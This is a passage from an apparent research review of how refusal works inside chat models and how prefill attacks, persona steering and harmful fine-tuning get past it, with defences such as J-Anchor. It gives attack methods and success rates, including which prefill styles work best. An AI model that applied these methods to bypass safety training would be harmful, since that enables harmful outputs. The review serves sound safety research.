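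Reversals like these were rare. Skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring one turned a harmful answer into a refusal, but another 170 refusals did not change. Most refusals therefore did not depend on any single layer tested. The experiment shows that later computation can decide the outcome after harm is readable, but not how often that computation goes wrong in normal use, when a model runs all its layers.

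Li and Harris also replaced the activation at the last prompt token of a harmless request about repairing security flaws with the activation from a matching request about exploiting them, at layer 16 only. The model first said that it was not capable of providing tutorials, then outlined how developers could repair the flaws. This is a single example, but it fits the separation between recognising what a user is asking for and deciding whether to decline. The replacement pushed the model towards refusal but changed only the opening of its reply.

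A model's persona can also block refusal at a late layer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction from prompts that gave the model a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were degenerate rather than clearly compliant. Projecting the persona direction out at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this mostly undid the change made at the same layer. Projecting it out at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, which suggests that the model still computed a refusal signal and that the persona kept it from affecting the output. Because the researchers chose to insert the persona at layer 20, the result does not show that a persona adopted from an ordinary prompt would act so late.

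### Before the first word and after it

For plain requests, harm can be read at the end of the request and in the middle layers, while refusal forms at the template tokens and depends on later layers. It is harder to establish how much the steps after the first word contribute, because most of these experiments read or changed activations in the prompt and then scored the whole reply.

Li and Harris came closest to separating the effects of processing the prompt from those of writing the reply. Their layer-skipping model gave harmful replies to about 42% of a set of disguised harmful requests. When it ran every layer while processing the prompt, the rate fell to about 10%. When it ran every layer only while writing the reply, the rate was still 36%. Restoring only layer 18 during prompt processing also helped considerably, but restoring it only during the reply made no difference.

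Some of this improvement came from the model refusing more often in general. Fully processing the prompt raised refusals on a set of harmless requests from 12% to about 28%. When every layer ran during both the prompt and the reply, those refusals fell to 7%, and harmful replies stayed low at about 8%. So computation during the reply had some effect, but for harmful requests, computation during the prompt mattered far more.

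Even this does not show that the constraint stopped having an effect before the first word. Later steps can attend to activations at the prompt tokens, so better processing of the prompt could have affected the model's choices throughout the reply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives tentative support for a longer process. In its multilingual model, adding a harm direction at every generation step recovered about 65% of refusals, but adding it in a single pass did not recover them. The repeated additions stopped working beyond layer 11 or 12, so within each step the harm signal had to arrive early enough for later layers to use it.

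The original ablation experiment also cannot show whether the models needed the refusal direction only at the header or throughout the reply, because Arditi and colleagues removed it from every token in both the prompt and the reply. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method intended to make safety last, builds on evidence that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply begins. It trains the two directions to occur together in both the prompt and the reply.

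Ordinary refusals of plain harmful requests, like Kwon's probe readings, are evidence against late recognition. They don't distinguish between the other three hypotheses, because a start-only gate, a repeated check and a constraint that faces little opposing pressure would all produce the same "I'm sorry". Once those words are in place, even a model without safety training tends to continue the refusal. The three hypotheses make different predictions only when a reply has already begun to comply.

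## Prefill attacks and the first few tokens

A prefill makes a reply begin by complying, and the remaining hypotheses differ about such replies. Prefilling is easy with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and whoever runs the model chooses the text it continues. Much of the research on these attacks starts from the diagnosis of shallow safety alignment.

### How far safety training reaches into a reply

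Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions. To measure how much two models differ in their predictions for the next token, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability the chat model gives to token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the probability the base model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. In an invented example with two possible tokens, the chat model gives 98% to refusing and 2% to complying, while the base model gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is about 1.09. If the chat model later gives 10% to refusing and the base model gives 5%, the divergence is about 0.02.

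The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer 330 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, they gave a chat model and its base version the request and the harmful text so far, and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions diverged much more at the first few positions than later in the answer, where the chat models predicted the next token much as their base versions did.

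Divergence measures how much two models differ, but not whether the difference makes the output safer, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. It can also be low even when a constraint matters over a long reply. Suppose safety training raises the chance that the model breaks off a harmful reply from 0.01% to 1% at every token. The divergence at each position is only about 0.04, but the model would abandon 63% of harmful replies within 100 tokens. Behavioural tests are therefore needed to show whether the constraint has any practical effect late in a reply.

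In the main behavioural test, the researchers prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the beginnings of the same harmful answers. Without a prefill, the model gave almost no harmful replies. With 5 tokens prefilled, it gave harmful replies to 42% of the requests. The rate rose to 52% with 10 tokens, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. This large jump followed by smaller increases is close to what a start-only gate would produce.

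Even with 40 tokens fixed, 43% of the replies were not harmful. A remaining constraint could explain some of these, but a reply can also be harmless because the model wanders off the subject or writes nothing useful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, with no constraint and no prefill, gave harmful replies to only 69% of the requests. This suggests that any constraint remaining in the chat model after 40 tokens was preventing few harmful replies, though the comparison is rough because the base model did not start from the same text.

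### Refusing openings as a shortcut

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the harmful requests, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" on 97%. Such openings make even a base model mostly harmless. Qi and colleagues found this effect in the base versions of both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In Gemma-7B, refusal openings cut the rate of harmful replies from 85% to between 1% and 14%, depending on the wording. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

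This would also explain some jailbreaks in which the attacker writes none of the reply. In one kind, a program searches for text that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In another, the attacker samples replies under different settings until one does not begin with a refusal. The second method got Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful replies to 55% of the requests in one set and 84% in another.

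Fine-tuning can remove the protection quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the same chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates to the weights, 76% after four and 88% after six. The training loss, which is high where the model assigns the training text a low probability, was largest at the first few tokens. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, and the resulting changes in the model's output probabilities were also largest there.

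If most of the protection lies in the opening of a reply, preserving the opening during fine-tuning should preserve the protection. The researchers tested this by penalising changes to the model's predictions heavily at the first five tokens and only lightly after them. The model fully fine-tuned this way gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements, because the researchers changed how much fine-tuning could alter the opening and observed the effect on safety. The result applies to replies that the model writes entirely by itself, where its own opening can still affect what follows.

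### Why training might concentrate on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods give a model little reason to learn safe behaviour beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals do not normally start with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own replies, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. If it did so once in 1,000 replies, 10,000 training replies would contain about ten chances to learn to recover.

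Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that token-by-token training itself causes these vulnerabilities. An earlier version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), calls it the "root cause". They argue that gradients are stronger at early tokens for two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

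Neither reason is convincing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so early tokens have no separate weights to receive the extra training. Late predictions pass through as many layers as early ones, and attention connects them directly to the request. Gradients from late predictions do flow back into the processing of early tokens, but they adjust that processing to improve the late predictions, which should help training reach later positions.

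The evidence for the account is also indirect. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but their main text reports no measurements of it. They instead count base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. On harmful requests, the count fell from about 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15. If training had failed to reach the later positions, one might expect more base-favoured tokens there. The researchers attribute the high early counts to competing pressures in training and the later counts to weak gradients, so their account could explain either a rise or a fall.

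The counts also fell on harmless prompts, from about 30 to 25, which suggests the decline is not specific to safety. The most common base-favoured tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and ordinary words. The comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

A simpler explanation for concentrated gradients is that training corrects a model most where its predictions are worst. For the standard training loss, the gradient on the score $z_v$ of token $v$ is

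$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{target}]$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for $v$ and the last term is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 2%, the gradient on that token's score is −0.98. At 95%, it is only −0.05. A base model finds "I cannot" improbable after a harmful request, but once those words are in place it finds the rest of a refusal quite natural. Refusal training would therefore make large corrections at the opening and small ones afterwards, whatever the position. The fine-tuning measurements by Qi and colleagues agree with this, since the gradients were large where the loss was large, although they come from undoing safety training and not from the original training.

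The two explanations differ on what ordinary training can achieve with different examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the usual token-by-token loss on 256 examples of refusals that follow harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. Harmful replies then stayed below 5% at all four prefill depths. Token-by-token training can evidently teach a model to refuse at later positions when the examples show it doing so, which favours the view that ordinary safety training lacks suitable examples.

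In another experiment, Bach and colleagues ran a base model alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every generation step and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models' scores. After a four-token prefill, this reduced harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%. The adjustment only magnifies existing differences, so it would have had no effect if the two models had agreed after the prefill. Some difference due to training therefore remained, but it was too weak to prevent the harmful replies until it was amplified.

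This is what we would expect if the constraint were outweighed. But four tokens is a short prefill, and the remaining difference may be confined to the next few positions. The adjustment also pushed the model's predictions very far from those of the base model, which could disrupt a harmful reply for reasons unrelated to safety. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by at most one or two points, so the adjustment probably didn't disrupt the model's output in general, although those benchmarks require little sustained writing.

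### Open-weight models in early 2026

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and its vulnerability might have been limited to early chat models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 newer models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and GPT-OSS. It used 179 plainly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefill with five versions of each. An attack counted as successful only if two automated judges, neither of which saw the prefill, both found that the model had given substantial help.

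No model resisted every attack. In six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests, except in Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it succeeded on about 32%. For nearly all models, at least one of the 23 kinds worked on close to 100% of requests. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates describe what a persistent attacker can achieve, and they overstate how often a single prefill works. With 23 kinds of prefill and five versions of each, the researchers made 115 attempts per request. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 99% of requests. Under the same assumption of independence, one kind of prefill, with its five versions, would reach a 90% rate if each attempt had about a 37% chance of success. When the researchers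 gave the models the same number of attempts without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests.

How well a prefill worked depended heavily on its content. Averaged over six recent models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on about 20% of requests. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47%, and the most effective kinds, which imitated official instructions or cited invented scholarship, succeeded on roughly 70%. If the constraint acted only at the start of a response, these differences should be much smaller, because all of these openings replace the refusal. The spread fits better with a constraint that is active but outweighed, since more persuasive openings would add more pressure to continue. However, several of the six models reason in writing before they answer, and a weak opening placed in that reasoning may have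 had little effect on the later decision.

When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 models, a successful attack typically produced harmful material in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained detailed and well-organised harmful content. Refusing at the boundary between reasoning and answer is consistent with a check at regular points, but also with a start-only gate that operates again when the model begins its answer.

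GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefills in its reasoning much better. All 23 kinds together succeeded on only 25% of requests, and the model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. But when the prefill skipped the reasoning and began the final answer, the success rate rose to at least 99%. The model's resistance therefore depended on reasoning before it answered. Reasoning gave little protection, though, when the attacker had written its conclusion. A prefill that imitated the way GPT-OSS deliberates about safety succeeded on 92% of requests.

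Qwen3-Next Thinking followed a similar pattern. The general prefills together succeeded on 75% of requests, and the best single kind succeeded on 32%. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 55%, and cutting the reasoning short after that prefill raised the success rate to 84%.

A safety constraint that stays active after a successful prefill might make the harmful reply less helpful without stopping it. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled models with versions whose weights other developers had edited to remove refusal. For the two Qwen3-Next models, an automated judge preferred the edited versions' answers in 86% and 92% of cases, finding them clearer, fuller or deeper. For GPT-OSS-120B, it preferred the prefilled model's answers in 87% of cases. The Qwen results could reflect a remaining constraint or an awkward prefilled opening. The GPT-OSS result was the opposite, perhaps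 because editing the weights damaged the model.

The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most of the requests needed knowledge more than complicated reasoning. They also left a systematic study of prefill length to future work. The survey shows that replacing the opening still works on newer models, but not whether their resistance levels off after a few tokens, as Llama-2's did.

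### Refusals that turn harmful

The opening of a reply does not always settle its outcome, because a model can begin by refusing and still go on to produce harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report many such cases in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code-writing model, on 300 harmful code requests with compliant answers. They then gave it 110 harmful requests, grouped by the probability the model assigned to a refusing opening, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal but went on to harmful content.

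| Probability of a refusing opening | Requests | Opened with a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

83 of the 110 replies turned harmful after a refusing opening. Reversals were somewhat less common when the model initially preferred refusal more strongly, but even when it was almost certain to open with a refusal, more than two-thirds of its replies turned harmful. By contrast, when Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with refusing words, the models rarely went on to give harmful answers. A refusing opening evidently has no fixed effect on the rest of a reply. It works because the model has learned that refusals usually continue, and further training can weaken that tendency.

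This counts against the idea that a decision at the opening is always enough. It does not show that the constraint acts later in an ordinary chat model, because Tian and colleagues had trained this one to produce harmful code. That training may have taught the model to supply the code while leaving its habit of apologising largely intact. The counts also do not show how soon each reply turned harmful, so the commitment point could have come just after the apology or much later.

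The result also seems to conflict with the experiment in which protecting the first five tokens preserved safety during fine-tuning. But the two studies used different models, training examples and requests, and Qi and colleagues also kept a light penalty on later tokens. Tian and colleagues found that protecting both the first prediction and the rest of the refusal worked better than protecting either alone, in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tried. Learning to start a refusal therefore appears to be partly separate from learning to continue one.

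Three models fine-tuned on harmful examples, including the Qwen model, complied with at least 97% of a set of harmful code requests. Probes at the end of the request could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in these models, so late recognition does not easily explain the failures.

### Whether a model treats the prefill as its own

Prefill experiments are meant to show what a model would do if it had begun to comply. They are weaker evidence of this if the model can tell that someone else wrote the opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They used harmless preferences, such as a choice between independent and big-budget video games, so that refusal training would not affect the results. They kept only questions where a model consistently chose the same option, then inserted text arguing for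 the other one.

When the inserted text was written as reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference in 49% of cases. The researchers also asked it afterwards whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output. It detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never said that its own text had been inserted. Across models, recognising an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. When the researchers prefilled the opening of Opus 4.5's direct answer, the model recognised the insertion but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted without recognising it in another 12%.

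A refusal that returns after a prefill may therefore come partly from a model's general tendency to return to its usual behaviour, which appears even with preferences about video games. Compliance is also ambiguous, because a model may continue text that it could identify as someone else's. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. Comparing harmful prefills with harmless ones that are equally out of character for the model would help to separate a safety constraint from this general tendency.

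Outside researchers can no longer run such tests in the usual way on the newest Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefilling to control the format and style of replies, except when the model was using extended thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* now states that prefilling either model's reply returns an error, as it did with Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5 has the same restriction. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for developers, dates the change to Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* is consistent with this, as it still demonstrates prefilling with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

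The restriction protects these models from a direct prefill by an outside user, but it is a rule of the interface and does not show how they would continue a harmful opening. The migration guide's entry on prefilling recommends using system prompt instructions instead and does not mention jailbreaks. Developers can still send Claude a conversation containing complete earlier replies that it did not write, but they can no longer make it continue from the middle of one.

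## Inside the model during a prefill attack

Researchers cannot tell from a model's reply to a prefilled request why it complied. The model may no longer have registered the harm, its refusal signal may have faded, or its tendency to continue the text may have been too strong. With open-weight models, researchers can read and change activations while the model processes the prefill. Two studies that did so give different explanations. Kwon attributes the attack's success mainly to ordinary text continuation. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a refusal signal that fades token by token.

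### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

A short, agreeable prefill nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Kwon's probe still gave the requests high harm scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests that the model answered after the prefill averaged 0.975, harmful requests it refused without a prefill averaged 0.966, and harmless requests averaged 0.055. Three other small models, two of them from other developers, showed the same pattern.

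The probe read the end of the prompt, which comes before the prefill, so its score for a given request had to be the same with and without the attack. But the scores were also very high, which means weak recognition doesn't explain the model's compliance.

The probe was also sensitive to wording. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests phrased like its training examples but only 0.49 for harmful requests from another collection.

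### Adding the missing signal

To find out what would restore refusal, Kwon first replaced the model's entire activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from harmful requests. Refusals returned to 100%. But the average activation from harmless requests had the same effect, so the replacement had only disrupted the continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing.

Adding only the harm direction at layer 12 raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. A few of the random ones did as well or better, so some of the effect again came from general disturbance.

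Kwon divided a window covering only the prefill and the next 18 tokens into two halves, with the second half beginning about eight tokens into the model's own text. Adding the direction in the first half worked far better than adding it in the second, and adding it in both worked no better than adding it in the first alone. The experiment therefore shows that the first few words matter much more than the next few, but it doesn't test the effect of adding the direction several sentences later.

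Most of the effect depended on adding the direction to the prefill's activations. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model generated, refusals stayed at or below 3%, compared with 57% in the same series of tests when the prefill was included. One possible reason is that every later token can attend to the prefill, so altering its activations changes the context the model continues from.

Adding the harm direction restored refusals to 86% after a one-word prefill, but the same strength restored them to no more than 12% after a long prefill that promised detailed instructions. Halving the strength in the main experiment removed the effect. These results would make sense if the added signal had to overcome an opposing influence that grew as the prefill committed the model further to complying.

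Kwon's richer intervention added the average difference between refusing and complying runs early in the reply. In a stricter test, on requests that had not been used to calculate that difference, it brought refusals to 74%, while a random change of the same size produced none. Results were similar in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 69% refusals under the intervention and 2% under the random change. In Qwen, the intervention raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

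The random control rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but adding the difference may start an apology without reversing the particular change that the prefill caused. During a normal refusal, the model is already writing an apology at those positions, so the difference includes whatever activity goes with writing one.

### Cutting attention to the prefill

The next experiment weakened the prefill's influence without adding any refusal signal. During the early steps of the reply, Kwon reduced the model's attention to the prefill tokens. If a token normally receives a share $a$ of the attention, and the prefill as a whole receives a share $A$, the new share is

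$$a' = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,a}{1-\lambda A}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the cut. At $\lambda = 1$ the token receives no attention, and the other tokens share what it would have received. The prefill normally received only about 8% of the attention, averaged over layers and heads.

Removing this small share of attention raised refusals to 24%, whereas removing an equal share from other parts of the prompt did not help. Cutting attention to the prefill only later in the reply left refusals at 4%, and a half-strength cut had no effect. The intervention could not affect the first generated token, because the model chooses it from the activations at the last prefill token. The experiment therefore tests only what keeps a harmful reply going once it has started.

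Harmful content fell more than refusals rose. An automated check detected harmful instructions in 51% of the prefilled replies, 18% after the early cut and 3% when the cut lasted the whole reply. Even with the longest cut, only 29% of replies were recognisable refusals, so in many cases the model evidently stopped giving harmful instructions without clearly declining the request.

To test whether the prefill had been suppressing a safety mechanism, Kwon repeated the early cut on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the matched cut elsewhere in the prompt left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the early cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, and the matched cut reduced it to 66%. These models had no trained refusal to suppress, so their dependence on the prefill must come from how language models generally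 continue text. Kwon concludes that the chat model depends on the prefill for the same reason, and that its training makes it refuse when the tendency to continue the prefill weakens.

This is a strong argument about why harmful content falls, but it explains less about why refusals return. Kwon therefore measured which tokens gained probability when the cut made complying tokens less likely. Refusal tokens gained 24% of the probability that complying tokens lost in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model, so safety training had left some tendency to refuse after a successful prefill. As Kwon acknowledges, the measurement can't show whether the prefill had been suppressing this tendency or whether the tendency was active all along but too weak.

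The constraint could still be working under either possibility. The model's ordinary tendency to continue the text can outweigh the constraint without switching it off. Kwon's conclusion is about the source of the pressure, so the constraint could still be active when the model commits to the harmful action.

Other jailbreaks may work by suppression. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) studied five models under attacks that reword the request. These attacks reduced the activity of features that refusal depends on. Amplifying the components that suppressed a feature was enough to turn refusals into compliance, but restoring any single feature rarely brought refusal back. These findings and the prefill result can both be right, because rewording a request changes how the model represents it and a prefill doesn't.

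### Following both signals through the prefill

Yang and colleagues measured the harmfulness representation and the refusal signal at every token from the assistant header onwards. They compiled a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", and a list of harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They then used the Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words, to find the directions in the activations that correspond to each list.

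For each direction, they measured how closely the activation pointed along it and compared the result with harmless conversations:

$$z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ is the measurement for the current token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless requests with ordinary answers. A score of 0 is typical of a harmless conversation. If the mean were 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.01, a measurement of 0.05 would give a score of 3.

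Both signals weakened during the prefill. By the end of it, the refusal signal had fallen to the harmless baseline, while the harmfulness signal remained above its own baseline and was still detectable as the model wrote the rest of the reply on its own. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply when an attack failed than when it succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this pattern refusal-state erosion.

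Taken at face value, this pattern is evidence against the idea that the model recognizes the harm too late, because the harm was readable inside the model throughout. It is also evidence against the idea that the safety constraint is active but outweighed, because a refusal signal should then be readable when the model commits to the harmful reply. A signal that appears at the header and then fades fits better with a constraint that acts only at the start of a reply.

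Other work supports the finding that harm remains readable. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that checks during a reply worked best when the harmful content appeared. However, those checks used a version of the model with extra safety training, so they are weaker evidence about the original model. The claim that the refusal signal fades matters more for the timing question, but it is harder to interpret.

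### Whether the decline is specific to attacks

One of Kwon's controls suggests that the decline may come from prefilling the reply at all, rather than from the attack's particular wording. Kwon measured how strongly activations at the first step of the reply pointed along the harm direction. For harmful requests, the value was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with the attack's prefill. It was lower still when Kwon kept the harmful requests but used unrelated prefills, at −0.82 for an opening introducing a fun fact and −0.11 for one agreeing to write a poem.

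The measurement evidently reflected the words at that position, so Kwon treated it only as an illustration. Yang and colleagues have no equivalent control. Their baseline comes from harmless requests with harmless answers, so it can't show how a harmless opening would affect the refusal signal after a harmful request. Kwon's result is a good reason to doubt that the decline in *J-Anchor* is specific to attacks. It isn't conclusive, because it concerns a harm direction at a single step, while the decline is in a separate refusal signal over many tokens.

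The design of the lens adds to this doubt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed which positions contribute most to the lens's readings and found that the readings largely reflect words the model is about to produce, along with a few concepts from particularly influential positions. A low refusal reading might then mean little more than that the model is unlikely to apologise next, which would be true after any opening that had started to answer the question.

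Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, dispute part of that analysis because it assumes that activations are normally distributed, and those of language models are not. In their account, the lens favours directions whose effects last over many tokens and are similar in different contexts. If so, it would tend to miss a refusal signal that changed quickly or took a different form for each request. The two theories differ on what the lens emphasises, but under either one a constraint could affect the output while the refusal reading is low.

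The text of the prefill could also explain why the two signals separate. In the longest attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, the prefill was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Text like this stays on a harmful subject while making an apology increasingly out of place. If the signals tracked only the subject and the likely next words, the harm signal would persist and the refusal signal would fade whether or not the model's safety training was still having an effect.

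A refusal signal can also be weak without any prefill. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects with and without the answer options. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused without the options, its activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. Adding the options lowered the similarity to about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and the model almost always chose a letter.

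Multiple-choice questions and prefills both make something other than a refusal the natural next token. To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a token that commonly opens refusals rose from under 1% to about 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. So the model could still have some tendency to refuse even when its refusal reading was near the harmless baseline. Removing the letter-favouring heads had a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B.

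Findings also depend on how researchers define the refusal signal. *HARC* used a direction that separates refusals from harmful replies, calculated over the first 32 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Yang and colleagues also tested, successful jailbreaks that used a persona or reworded the request produced strong harmfulness and refusal signals during the harmful reply. *HARC* interprets this as refusal activity that came too late to change the outcome. These were not prefill attacks, and *HARC* measured each signal at its peak token, so the refusal signal may have been brief. Even so, a refusal signal doesn't always disappear during a harmful reply.

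A direct test would pair harmful requests with harmless prefills of the same length and style as the attack, and track the same refusal signal. If the signal fell just as far, the drop would reflect having begun any answer. A much smaller drop would be better evidence that harmful prefills weaken refusal in particular. Until this test is run, the lens readings are compatible with both a constraint that is active but outweighed and one that operates only at the start of a response.

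### Restoring refusal as a defence

Changing the signal gives more direct evidence than reading it. The defence that Yang and colleagues built, also called J-Anchor, first measures both signals at the assistant header, before the model has processed any of the prefill. If neither is high enough there, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction:

$$z^{*} = \rho \,\max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

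The two scores on the right come from the header, and $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. If the refusal score at the header is 2, the harm score is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score then falls to 0.5 during the prefill, the defence adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it by 5.5. Once the model is writing freely, the defence acts only when the refusal score drops below its value at the header.

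The following results are for 313 harmful requests, with either a short prefill or a 500-token one. The last column shows refusals of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful replies, short prefill | Harmful replies, 500-token prefill | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
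| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

The defended models scored within three percentage points of the undefended models on two sets of mathematics problems. The choice of direction mattered in three of the four models. When random directions replaced the refusal directions, the rate of harmful replies to short prefills remained between 34% and 50% in the Llama and Qwen models. But in Gemma 4, random directions reduced the rate to 0.3%, almost as low as with the refusal directions.

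The Gemma result resembles Kwon's finding that harmless activations could restore refusal as well as harmful ones. In some models, disturbing the continuation is enough to stop an attack. The scoring makes this hard to distinguish from a return of refusal, because an attack counts as successful only if the reply is harmful. A model that produced nothing useful would therefore be scored as safe, just like one that refused.

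"Restoring" also understates how strong the intervention is. Its target strength is two or three times that of the signals at the header, so its success shows that a strong enough refusal signal can stop the attack, but not that the model would have refused if the prefill had left its original signal unchanged.

The results for 500-token prefills are harder to reconcile with a gate that operates only at the start of a response, since refusal directions apparently still work long after the opening. But the defence changes activations throughout the prefill as well as in the reply, and it may depend on the changes to the prefill. Kwon's much smaller experiment found that the harm direction had almost no effect unless it was also added to the prefill. Applying the defence only after the prefill would show whether a refusal signal introduced at that point is enough.

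Yang and colleagues measured the figures for harmless requests without a prefill. Many of these requests would also not have triggered the initial check, so the defence would not have intervened. The figures therefore show that the defence usually leaves ordinary conversations alone, but they do not show what it does when a developer prefills an answer for a legitimate reason, such as setting its format. On a second set of harmless requests, scored by a different automated judge, Gemma 4's refusal rate rose from 3% to about 12%.

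### Attention heads with opposing effects

Deng and colleagues identified the safety heads and continuation heads by comparing two prompts that contained the same agreeable phrase. When the phrase came at the end of the user's turn, the model usually refused. When it came just after the user's turn, as a prefill, the model complied more often.

To find the attention heads behind the difference, they copied the activation of one head at a time from the second prompt into the first and measured how the model's output probabilities changed. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, had large effects. They then switched off the most important heads during the attack and classified each by whether the attack became more or less successful.

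In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16% of one set of requests. Removing three safety heads raised the success rate to 34%, removing three continuation heads lowered it to 11%, and removing three random heads left it at about 16%. Amplifying the continuation heads had a much larger effect, but it may push the model well outside its normal range. Removal is a better guide to what these heads contribute in an ordinary attack, and it shows a modest contribution.

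This is some of the most direct evidence that the constraint was active but outweighed. If the safety heads had no influence during a prefill attack, removing them wouldn't have made the attack more successful. But the result doesn't show when they had that influence, because Deng and colleagues do not describe limiting the removal to the reply. The heads might have acted while the model was processing the request, with later tokens using the result.

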